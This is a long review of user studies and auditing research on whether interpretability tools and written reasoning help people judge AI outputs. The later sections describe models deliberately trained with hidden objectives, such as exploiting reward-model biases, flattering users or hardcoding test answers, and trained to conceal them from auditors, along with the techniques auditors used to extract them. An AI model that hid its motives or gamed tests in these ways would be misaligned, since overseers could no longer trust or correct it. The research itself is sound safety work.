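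Players with fixed concepts were more accurate than those who saw only the suggested move (one-sided test, p = .042). This is some evidence that readable concepts help even when people can't change them. But each group had only 13 players, and the researchers didn't report separately how players treated right and wrong suggestions.

With the weaker model, players who changed concepts did much better than players who could have but didn't. We would expect this if spotting a misread card helps, but these players chose whether to intervene. Across all players who could change concepts, the difference was not significant (p = .195).

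Players did seem to notice misread cards. As the games went on, they made fewer changes to concepts the model had got right, but still made about two changes per hand when it had misread something. Furby and colleagues infer that players had learned how the model worked and had stopped experimenting with correct concepts.

They also report that players agreed with the model more often when they changed concepts (87% against 77%), which they interpret as greater trust and possibly too much trust. However, a player counted as agreeing if the chosen move matched any of the model's suggestions, before or after the changes. Someone who tries several settings may see several suggestions and so have more chances to match one. Agreement with the first suggestion was almost the same whether players changed concepts or not (76.7% and 77.1%). A player could also adjust the concepts until the model recommended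 the move they already wanted to make, which would raise agreement without any increase in trust.

In both studies, people's changes often made the concept values more accurate but not the model's answers. Only 14 of the clinicians' 93 changes altered the diagnosis. Koh and colleagues' simulated corrections had raised accuracy well above that of a standard network, but real people change only a few concepts, sometimes just to see what happens. Furby and colleagues suggest that the models also weigh concepts differently from people. Leakage could have a similar effect, because a predictor may not treat a concept's true value as the concept's name suggests.

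Bogani and colleagues criticise the blackjack interface for giving people continuous sliders for concepts that are either true or false. A player who can see the dealer's ten has no obvious way to interpret "0.6". In their own experiments, each click switched a concept on or off. But this hid how strongly the model had detected the concept, so the same on/off settings could produce different answers, and they warned participants of this in the instructions.

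### How many concepts people can use

Bogani and colleagues limited themselves to six concepts, and Furby and colleagues put theirs in a scrollable list so that fewer were visible at once. Both cite 2023 work by Ramaswamy and colleagues. Furby and colleagues report that participants in that work preferred to see no more than 32 concepts.

People may prefer to see more concepts than they can check. At two seconds each, checking 32 concepts would take about a minute, much longer than most people would spend on a photograph of a bird. When the clinicians in Furby and colleagues' study intervened, they changed an average of two or three of the 22 concepts. They may have read the others and found them correct, or not looked at them at all. Thirty-two therefore seems to be the most concepts people will tolerate, rather than the number they can use.

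A model could shorten the list by selecting only a few of its concepts for each case, as Panousis and Marcos's model does. But the person then can't check the concepts the model left out, and an omission could be as serious as a wrong entry.

### Guessing from the concepts whether a model is right

Panousis and Marcos's Clarity score combines a model's accuracy with the precision and sparsity of its concepts. To test whether people's trust follows this score, they recorded which concepts each of eight models used for each of 100 bird photographs, giving 800 combinations. Fifty people each judged 30 of these. For each combination, participants saw up to 70 concepts, each with a number for how strongly it supported or opposed the model's answer. They rated from the concepts alone whether the model had identified the bird correctly, on a scale from −2 (almost sure it was wrong) to 2 (almost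 sure it was right).

Panousis and Marcos define trust in a model as its average rating. Across the eight models, trust correlated very strongly with Clarity (r = 0.97) and nearly as strongly with precision alone (r = 0.94). Trust correlated negatively with the models' actual accuracy (r = −0.47), but with only eight models, this could easily be due to chance (p = .24).

The study measured how much people trusted the models, but not whether that trust was calibrated. If it had been calibrated to accuracy, people should have trusted the more accurate models more. Instead, they trusted models whose concepts were usually present in the photographs. This is a sensible criterion, but some of the models in Panousis and Marcos's paper reached high accuracy with concepts that were mostly wrong, so people who judge such models by their concepts will reject many correct answers.

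Each identification in the study was either right or wrong, so the study could have tested calibration just by comparing people's ratings of correctly identified birds with their ratings of the rest. A high average rating doesn't show calibration, because people could give high ratings to both the model's right and wrong answers.

Panousis and Marcos believe that models with low Clarity leave people unable to judge whether an answer is right, but their figures do not establish this. Models that relied on a vision-language model for their concepts received an average rating of −0.03, with a standard deviation of 1.38. The standard deviation would be 1.41 if people used all five ratings equally often, so many people must have felt fairly sure one way or the other despite the near-zero average. The average also doesn't measure how often they were right.

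### Examples instead of concepts

Some models compare an input with examples instead of listing concepts. A *prototype-based* model learns typical examples from its training images and bases its answer on how closely a new image resembles them. Someone who disagrees that the new image resembles an example has a reason to doubt the answer, even if they can't say how the two differ.

Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, tested a model of this kind with sonographers, who estimated from ultrasound images how far a pregnancy had progressed. They worked in three stages, and by the last they could see both the model's estimate and its explanation. Nicolson measured how far the sonographers' estimates moved towards the model's, how large their errors were, and how often they relied on the model too much, too little or appropriately.

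Explanations could reduce both trust and performance when they did not match how the sonographers made their own decisions, although researchers usually assume that explanations increase trust. If a sonographer judges age by one part of the image and the model uses another, even a true explanation may lead the sonographer to think the model has made a mistake and reject a good estimate.

The sonographers disagreed about whether the explanations were useful, and their ratings formed two clusters, so an average rating would describe few of them. Averages could also hide differences in performance. If explanations reduced error by two days for half of a group and increased it by two days for the other half, the average change would be zero. A hospital that looked only at that average would miss the chance to give explanations to the people they helped.

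One way to avoid a mismatch between what the model and the user consider similar is to train the model's embedding on people's similarity judgements, so that the examples it chooses also look similar to the user. This would make the comparisons easier to follow, but it could also make shared mistakes harder to catch. For example, if both the model and the doctor group a harmful lesion with harmless ones, the model will show a harmless example that the doctor finds convincing.

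The choice of examples matters as well as the embedding. A system that displays only examples of its predicted diagnosis gives the doctor evidence only for that diagnosis, even when it is wrong. Casolin and colleagues found that examples could increase reliance on wrong advice. Displaying the most similar example of each possible diagnosis would at least let the doctor see the alternatives.

### Which studies counted the errors people caught

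These studies measure "trust" and "reliance" differently, so they are easy to misread together. The table lists what each study compared and what it counted.

| Study | Answer-only comparison | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogani and colleagues, emails | Yes | Accuracy when the model was right and when it was wrong | Fixed concepts helped people reject wrong answers |
| Bogani and colleagues, birds | Yes | Accuracy when the model was right and when it was wrong | No significant effect on wrong answers |
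| Furby and colleagues, clinicians | No | Overall agreement and accuracy | Less agreement in cases with changed concepts, similar accuracy |
| Furby and colleagues, blackjack | Yes | Overall agreement and accuracy | Higher accuracy with fixed concepts |
| Panousis and Marcos | No | Average rating of each model | More trust in models with more precise concepts |
| Nicolson | Model's estimate without explanations | Errors, trust, and over- and underreliance | Explanations could reduce trust and performance |

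Only Bogani and colleagues' experiments both compare showing people concepts with showing them the answer alone and report how often people rejected a concept bottleneck model's wrong answers. Concepts had a significant benefit in one of the two experiments, the one with vaguer concepts. Under the conditional position, the benefit should have appeared in the bird experiment instead, because its concepts were easier to check and the birds were less familiar. The bird experiment's results for overall accuracy fit that position better, but only among people who chose to use the concepts.

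A more decisive experiment would keep the model 80% accurate but have each person judge 50 or 100 items instead of ten, so that each person sees ten or twenty mistakes. Two mistakes give researchers little to measure, and adding many more to the same ten items could make people suspicious of the model simply because it was less accurate. A longer experiment would also show whether people keep checking the concepts after the novelty has worn off, as they would have to in a hospital or an office.

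## Whether chatbot users judge better when shown internal states or reasoning

Chatbot users see a reply, and sometimes a passage in which the model appears to reason towards it, but no list of concepts to compare with a photograph. Researchers have tried adding a chart of what the model's activations indicate about its behaviour, and have compared different versions of the written reasoning. Their studies ask participants to judge different things, such as how flattering a chatbot is, whether an answer is right, or how well they themselves have done.

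### From activations to a flattery score

People who design their own chatbot write a *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. An instruction to be supportive could also make the chatbot agree with whatever the user says, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) built a display to warn designers about such traits before they start chatting.

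To find the direction for a trait, they had a language model write five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair told the chatbot to show the trait, and the other told it to do the opposite. They combined every prompt with 40 questions, which gave 400 replies, and used another language model to discard replies that didn't follow the prompt. They then averaged the activations for each kind of reply and subtracted one average from the other.

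Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average activation is (2, 3) for sycophantic replies and (−1, −1) for honest ones. The direction for sycophancy is the difference, v = (3, 4). If the chatbot's current activation is a = (1, 3), its score is

(a · v) / ‖v‖² = (1 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (3² + 4²) = 15 / 25 = 0.6.

(This formula comes from a later version of the display; the first version divided by the length of v instead of its square.) To turn scores into percentages, the researchers write extreme prompts and record how high the scores go. If the highest is 1.2, the display shows this chatbot as 50% sycophantic and 0% honest. Each trait has a wedge in a circular chart, with longer wedges for stronger traits.

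Zero on this scale isn't necessarily neutral. In the example, an activation halfway between the two averages is (0.5, 1). It scores 0.22, so the display would show the chatbot as 18% sycophantic. The published formula does not correct for this.

To check the scores, Karny and colleagues had a language model write system prompts for each trait at five levels of intensity. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for empathy, toxicity and three other traits, but only about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for a tendency to make things up.

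### Designing a chatbot with the display

In the first study, 80 people each wrote a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show each trait. Then 42 of them saw the display, while the rest saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone chatted with their chatbot for up to ten minutes and could rewrite the prompt at any time.

People's predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of 15 traits. (The researchers left out a sixteenth, toxicity, because none of the chatbots registered as toxic.) People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic and honest, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated. But their predictions followed the scores to some extent. For empathy the correlation was 0.68, so people had a fair idea of which prompts would produce more empathy, even though they overestimated the amount.

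The size of the misjudgments depends partly on how the display works. Shorter prompts produced more extreme scores than longer prompts with the same meaning, which nobody could have known in advance. Karny and colleagues also acknowledge that their rating scale may have made people's predictions look more extreme than they intended. The finding that people misjudged 11 of 15 traits may therefore be partly due to their not knowing the display's units.

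People made all of these predictions before anyone saw the display, so the study can't show whether it made them more accurate. The display didn't change how people designed their chatbots. People with the display tried an average of 1.64 prompts and people without it tried 1.58, and the finished chatbots had similar scores. The display also didn't make people more confident that they could foresee unintended behaviour, but they rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7.

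After the chat, people who had seen the display trusted their chatbot more than those who had not (5.60 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale, p = .042). The gap was a little under half of the typical spread in people's ratings (Cohen's d = 0.46). Karny and colleagues conclude that the display raised trust. However, the group that saw the display was already slightly more trusting beforehand, and the change in trust from before to after did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .437). Even if the display did raise trust, the study provides no evidence that the increase was warranted.

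One participant's experience shows what the designers hoped the display would do. The participant had asked for truth and honesty, saw on the display that the chatbot gave these values little priority, and then received false information from the chatbot.

### Following a conversation turn by turn

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested an improved display with 246 people. The display covered six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, and the requested level of each trait now explained at least 90% of the variation in that trait's scores.

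Each participant had two sessions, one with an ordinary assistant and one with a chatbot willing to play any character. They read the system prompt, rated the chatbot on the six traits, chatted for ten minutes and rated it again. Nobody had a display in the first session. In the second, the researchers assigned people at random to one of three conditions:

- 81 people had no display, only a list of the traits.
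- 85 people had a *single-turn* display, a chart based on the system prompt that never changed.
- 80 people had a *multi-turn* display, which updated the chart after every message. It also traced a chosen trait through the conversation and highlighted the largest change at each turn.

The researchers put ratings and scores on the same scale from −1 to 1 and measured each person's error as

error = √(average of (rating − score)² over the six traits).

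Someone whose ratings are off by 0.5 on every trait has an error of 0.5. A chatbot's scores changed during the chat, so the researchers had several scores to compare the ratings with. The table gives effect sizes, and a negative value means a smaller error.

| Rating and benchmark | Either display against none | Multi-turn against single-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chat, against the system prompt's scores | d = −0.49 | Same chart at this stage |
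| After the chat, against the system prompt's scores | d = −0.34 | No significant difference |
| After the chat, against the final scores | d = −0.35 | No significant difference |
| After the chat, against the average scores | d = −0.36 | d = −0.32 (p = .037) |

Both displays brought people's ratings closer to the scores, but the multi-turn display did better than the other only when ratings were compared with the average score over the whole conversation. Karny and colleagues made this comparison their main outcome and argue that it fits the task best because people were rating everything they had seen. The instructions didn't settle this, because they asked people to rate the traits now that they had observed the conversation and didn't mention an average. The researchers also hadn't preregistered their predictions, so the p-value of .037 deserves some caution.

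The displays gave no clear advantage on the final scores, even though the multi-turn chart showed those scores at the end of the chat. People who copied the chart would have come closest to them. The researchers suggest that people may instead have combined what they saw over several turns. The displays helped mainly with the role-playing chatbot, whose scores varied more.

People without a display rated their ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale after the study than before it (p = .046), although they had become no more accurate. People with a display showed no such increase. Karny and colleagues take this as a sign that the displays temper overconfidence. That is plausible, but the reported tests compare each group only with its own earlier ratings, so they don't establish that the change in confidence differed between groups.

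### When the chart and the conversation disagree

One participant asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends, ignored the multi-turn display, and gave the chatbot the highest possible empathy rating. The chatbot's empathy score had been negative at every turn, averaging −0.38. Karny and colleagues treat the rating as a large error, though they say the replies read as supportive.

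The participant may have been right. If zero on the empathy scale is not neutral, a chatbot could be fairly warm and still have a negative score. The validation would not have revealed this, because it measured how closely the scores rose with the requested level of empathy, not whether zero was neutral. The direction for empathy also came from replies that a language model had judged by their text.

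Karny and colleagues reply that text can conceal what matters. A model might give in to a user's bias at the expense of the facts without this being apparent in its response, and a chart based on activations could then show the user what the conversation doesn't. But the study had no independent measure of such hidden tendencies, so we can't tell from it whether a chatbot only sounded kind or the scale's zero was in the wrong place.

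The same doubt applies to the first session, where people without a display gave ratings further from the scores after ten minutes of conversation than before it. Their average error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing chatbot. Talking to a chatbot may mislead people about it, or the scores may measure something other than what people notice in conversation.

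Sycophancy seems to have been particularly hard to display. In simulated conversations with the assistant, messages designed to make it more empathetic raised its empathy score by 0.66 on average, while messages designed to make it sycophantic raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06. The messages may not have made the model much more sycophantic, or the score may not have captured the change. Either way, users watching the chart for sycophancy might have seen little.

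### Why written reasoning is a different object

Many chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is text that the model produces word by word, like the answer, rather than an internal state such as an activation. The text influences the answer, because the model computes later words partly from earlier ones, but it may leave out other things that influenced the answer. For example, a model might recall the solution to a famous puzzle, yet write a page of steps that appear to derive it.

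*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites earlier work in which a model's written reasoning did not accurately reflect the factors that determined its answer. The paper therefore treats written reasoning as something for people to read and check, without claiming that it records the model's computation. Users may not see the original text of that reasoning. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries instead.

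Even so, readers can check the reasoning against the question. A sound argument proves the answer however the model found it, as does the route through Fok and Weld's maze. Studies of written reasoning therefore test whether people can follow and criticise an argument, not whether they can see inside a model.

### Finding a mistake in the steps

Lim and colleagues tested whether 50 people recruited in university classes could find mistakes in reasoning written by GPT-5. The model wrote out its reasoning in six formats for problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge, all of which it solved correctly in every format. The researchers then planted a single mistake, such as a wrong sum or a false premise, in some of the passages. Participants had to say whether there was a mistake and, if so, in which step.

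| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms in sound reasoning | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

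People did best with plain steps. With the most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, they missed the faulty step more than 40% of the time. They most often chose a series of smaller problems as the format that made errors easiest to locate. It helped them find mistakes, but they also reported more nonexistent mistakes with it than with any other format.

More structure may give people more to inspect without helping them identify which parts matter. Participants noticed changes of approach most often in the template format, but agreed least about which of its steps led most directly to the answer.

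The study is small for a comparison of six formats. Each person judged each format once in this task, so the false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% correspond to about 2 cases in 26 and 5 in 24. The formats also differed in length and wording, which could explain some of the differences in results. People who are good at finding a planted mistake when asked to look for one can also still accept a wrong answer when they are busy with something else.

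### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod and colleagues asked people whether an AI's answers were right. They chose mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, and recruited high-school graduates, who would know the basics but probably couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

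There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw one addition, which was either the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation written afterwards in favour of the answer, or a *two-sided* explanation arguing for and against it.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 53.8% |
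| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 58.3% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 60.4% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people shown the full reasoning separated right answers from wrong ones just as well as people shown the two-sided explanation, but they were more willing to accept answers of both kinds. Even the summary group accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the group that saw only the answer. These figures don't fully support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the other kinds mainly persuaded them to accept more answers.

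The two-sided explanation produced the least overreliance, but its advantage over the answer alone was about seven points, and each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference could easily be due to chance. So could the 15-point gap in discrimination between the full reasoning and the answer alone.

The better kind of explanation would depend on how often the AI is right. In this study it was right half the time, and the two groups had the same accuracy. If the AI were right 80% of the time, and each group still accepted right answers and wrong answers as often as it did in the study, people shown full reasoning would judge 69% of answers correctly, compared with 65% for people shown two-sided explanations. Both groups would do worse than someone who accepted every answer. Two-sided explanations would be better if the AI were usually wrong.

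People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. They rated 83% of the one-sided explanations as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, although another model had written them afterwards. They rated only 56.5% of the full reasoning as helpful, although it was the only text the AI had produced on the way to its answer. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 36% and judged 67% correctly. Most of the answers with reasoning they found unhelpful were wrong, so a muddled argument seems to have been a useful warning.

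### Judging one's own performance

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) studied whether an AI's written reasoning helps people judge how well they have done with its help. In a preregistered experiment, 559 people worked on ten logic problems of the kind used in American law school admissions. They had to consult a chatbot at least once per problem, and afterwards estimated how many they had solved. The researchers promised extra pay for an accurate estimate.

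| | Answer only | Summary of reasoning | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Estimated number solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

All three groups considerably overestimated their scores. The overestimate was significantly larger for people shown the full reasoning than for people shown only the answer. Both groups estimated almost the same scores, but the group shown the full reasoning performed worse.

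Summaries did not make people's estimates of their scores more accurate, contrary to what Fernandes and colleagues had predicted. Within each group, people who estimated higher scores had done barely better than those who estimated lower ones. People were about five or six points out of 100 more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, and the format did not reliably change this gap.

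The harm from full reasoning is hard to attribute to the reasoning itself. GPT-5's full reasoning isn't available, so the group shown full reasoning used a different model, gpt-oss-20b. The problems were chosen so that both models scored five out of ten, but people could ask follow-up questions, and the models may have differed in how well they replied. People in that group also had to press a button to see the answer. The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is easier to interpret because both groups used GPT-5. The summary raised trust without improving performance or self-knowledge.

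About 35% of participants shown full reasoning, and 28% of those shown summaries, said they used the chatbot as their main source of answers. Some made their own summaries by asking for the full reasoning to be shorter or simpler. A smaller group worked out an answer first and then used the reasoning to challenge it, which Fernandes and colleagues think interfaces should encourage. They don't recommend relying on people's own reports of how carefully they think, because participants who said they planned and monitored their thinking more tended to overestimate their scores more (r = .18).

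They also suggest that people mistake a pleasant interaction for good performance. People who found the system more enjoyable overestimated their scores more, even after the analysis controlled for trust. But participants rated their enjoyment at the end, so believing they had done well may have made them rate it higher.

### Whether a display has to measure what people judge

These results suggest that a display helps when it measures what a person has to judge. People who saw the activation charts, which measured a chatbot's traits, gave ratings closer to those measurements. Written reasoning didn't improve people's estimates of how many problems they had solved, which it does not measure. Fregosi and colleagues' confidence labels are also consistent with this interpretation, since they helped most when they matched whether the answer was right.

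For the charts, though, the agreement is partly circular, because Karny and colleagues used the same scores for the display and the answer key. The largest effect, d = −0.49, came when people rated the chatbot with the chart beside the rating form, and the researchers describe this as mainly a check that people understood the chart. If the scores were wrong, seeing the chart could still bring people's ratings closer to the answer key while making those ratings less accurate.

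The reasoning studies also make it doubtful that directly measuring what people have to judge is necessary or sufficient to help them judge it. Palod and colleagues' full reasoning and two-sided explanations didn't measure whether an answer was right, but people who saw them seemed better at judging that, perhaps because they had something to examine. Lim and colleagues showed people exactly what they had to judge, but people given the template format still failed to find the mistake almost half the time.

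A better test of activation charts would need a benchmark that doesn't come from the chart. For sycophancy, researchers could ask people to predict whether a chatbot will agree with a false claim later in the conversation, then present the claim to the chatbot. One group would see scores computed from activations, a second would see scores from a language model that had read only the conversation, and a third would see no scores. Karny and colleagues rejected text-based scores because they can capture only what is in the text. If that limitation matters to users, the group with activation scores should predict better than the group with text-based scores.

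## Whether specialists and AI auditors can check on behalf of others

Most chatbot users will never study a chart of activations, however accurate it is. Specialists could do this for them by examining a model before its release and publishing their findings. The public would then base its trust on those findings, as people rely on regulators to review drug trials.

One audit can serve everybody who uses the model. Spread over ten million users, a 1,000-hour investigation amounts to about a third of a second each, less than it takes to check one concept. Unlike someone looking at a single answer, specialists can also compare thousands of inputs, search the training data and alter activations to test a suspicion, so they might find faults that no single case would reveal. The disappointing user studies don't count against this proposal, because users wouldn't have to inspect anything.

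Relying on an expert's check depends on Jacovi and Miller's condition that the expert must be able to find what is wrong with the model. Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations rarely revealed a planted cue to someone who didn't know what to look for, and auditors often don't know either. Audits also mostly assess the model as a whole, so learning that auditors found no hidden aim doesn't help a patient judge whether the model is right about a particular rash.

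### One model with a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one team hides a behaviour in a model and other teams look for it. The first team knows what it hid, so it can score the others. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025, with a version of Claude that exploited weaknesses in *reward models*, the models that score a chatbot's replies during training.

According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the researchers first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as preferring recipes with chocolate, but others could hurt people, such as preferring not to advise them to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. To win, auditors had to find the single motive behind the odd behaviours.

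VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that four teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. The three that could examine the model's weights and a sample of its training data found it. The fourth could only send the model messages through a public-style interface, and it failed. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, these results don't show which mattered more, and four teams are too few to rule out differences in skill.

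The auditors who used sparse autoencoders found features that were active when the hidden objective was at work, even on innocent questions. Later experiments suggest that these features helped partly by leading auditors to the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI auditors could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the invented study. A developer looking for an accidental fault may have no such documents to find.

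Some auditors also got around the concealment without looking inside the model. The researchers had trained the model not to reveal its secret when it wrote as the assistant. Marks told VentureBeat that if an auditor made it write the user's next message instead, that message would sometimes reveal the secret.

That trick did not work in a public copy of the experiment. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained an openly available Llama model on the same documents. With the original model, having it write as the user revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and asking it for a third-person account of the assistant did so in 11.4%. After the new model was trained to conceal its biases, both rates were close to zero.

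Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used an ordinary sparse autoencoder and found one feature that was active when the model added a country's population in brackets, recommended a film for no reason, or acted on several other biases. But in the original Llama model, the feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical text. An auditor who relied on a label based on such text might have overlooked it, but the researchers knew which behaviours to compare it with. They didn't run an auditing game, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team win.

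### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI auditor can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that, working alone, found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many copies and used another process to combine their findings. They had developed the agent on the same game, though, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

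*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested AI auditors on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours and conceal it. The behaviours included flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and passing coding tests by writing the expected answers into the program. Four models learned each behaviour, two from example conversations and two from documents describing it. In each pair, one model learned to conceal the behaviour from examples of evasive replies. The other was also penalised for confessing, which worked better.

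The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

| What the auditor had besides chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
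| Special prompting techniques, used unaided | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing as the user, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |

The second row uses the same techniques as the last three rows. In text completion, the auditor removes the chat format and has the model continue a plain passage. The helper wrote many varied prompts for each technique, ran them all, and returned the results. Haiku seldom did this on its own. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, Haiku never used it.

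These techniques probably succeed partly because of how the researchers trained the models. A model that has learned a behaviour from documents may reproduce those documents when it continues plain text. With the helper, text completion found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models trained this way. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

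Five of the other tools used the model's activations. The table shows how much they raised or lowered the success rate on average.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Weaker concealment | Stronger concealment |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| From conversations | +0.9 points | −3.8 points |

The gains and losses almost cancel out, partly because of one tool that changed the activations to make the model more honest. Models altered this way often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor's success rate fell to 22.3%. The published averages imply a gain of about three points for the other four tools. The *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, was the best at reading them. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average.

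Sparse autoencoders did help in some cases. One model expressed scepticism whenever a conversation turned to specific AI legislation. With chat alone, the auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to regulation and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two of the assisted prompting techniques.

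AuditBench therefore gives auditors little reason to prefer readable features to well-designed questions. But a more capable auditor might use the features better, and all the main results come from versions of one Llama model.

### Having the evidence and missing the fault

Before giving their tools to the auditor, Sheshadri and colleagues tested them separately by judging whether the output contained useful clues to the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the auditor. The team calls this difference the *tool-to-agent gap*. It resembles the result of the apartment experiments, where people could see the weight on bathrooms and still overestimated the price.

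Some of the gap comes from auditors underusing tools or using them badly. When Haiku could choose the opening words of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

A tool can also draw attention away from better leads. In one condition, the auditor received 50 summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated system that tries to provoke worrying behaviour. Auditors that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without them. In half of the runs where they read the summaries, auditors used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri helped expose models that gave in to users who were wrong, but auditors with the summaries missed other behaviours that auditors usually find by chatting with the model. Overall, auditors succeeded in 30.9% of runs with the summaries and 35.5% without them.

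Other auditors drew the wrong conclusion from relevant evidence. For the model that cheated on coding tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Petri's summaries of another model described quite directly how it grew more enthusiastic during a conversation, but auditors mistook this for sycophancy.

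Fok and Weld's distinction between finding an answer and checking it applies to auditing. An auditor that suspects a model of cheating on tests can check by giving the model an impossible problem and reading its code. A list of features makes that suspicion easier to form only if the auditor can tell which of many possible faults the features indicate.

### Reading a motive without the training data

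Natural language autoencoders might narrow the gap because a motive can be described in words. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the hidden-objective game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They trained their describer and reconstructor on general text that excluded the invented Oxford documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the published game.

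Anthropic reports that the auditor found the motive between 12% and 15% of the time when it had the descriptions, without seeing any training data. It succeeded less than 3% of the time without the descriptions, even with other tools for reading activations.

In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed that the reply included chocolate, and read descriptions from different points in the reply. Some of these descriptions attributed the behaviour to "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders showed features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting them. The descriptions helped the auditor explain the habits it had found, but didn't help it find significantly more.

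Descriptions also raised the success rate when the auditor could search all of the training data, but they didn't help when it could search only the early training documents, where a search for "reward model" led almost immediately to the invented study. Auditors did better with only the early documents than with all the data. When they had all the data, they mostly searched the later stages of training, where they seemed to think the fault came from.

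This is the strongest evidence that readable internal states can help an auditor, but the researchers had advantages that a real auditor might lack. They read activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned some of the habits but never reward models. An auditor investigating an unknown fault would have to either guess which layer to read or train a pair of models for each of several layers.

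The scoring also changed. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the auditor's reports with an extended version of an earlier rubric. The researchers thought the earlier rubric gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause to give it more. The change is reasonable, but descriptions are particularly good at producing such evidence, so some of their advantage may depend on the new clause. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the results agreed, then kept it fixed for all the runs.

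The describer was a copy of the hidden-objective model and had already learned about the Oxford study, so its mentions of reward-model biases may not have come from the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to know whether the model has learned about these biases, but it matters more for the claim that the motive was active while the model wrote the recipe.

### Predicting when an answer would change

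Researchers planted all of these faults. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for behaviour that nobody had planted and tested whether tools for reading activations could help explain it.

In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B described a short function for generating random numbers. The function took two inputs called "max" and "min", and for the inputs 10 and 2 it returned a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The input names apparently caused the mistake, because it fell from 26 of 30 replies to 1 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

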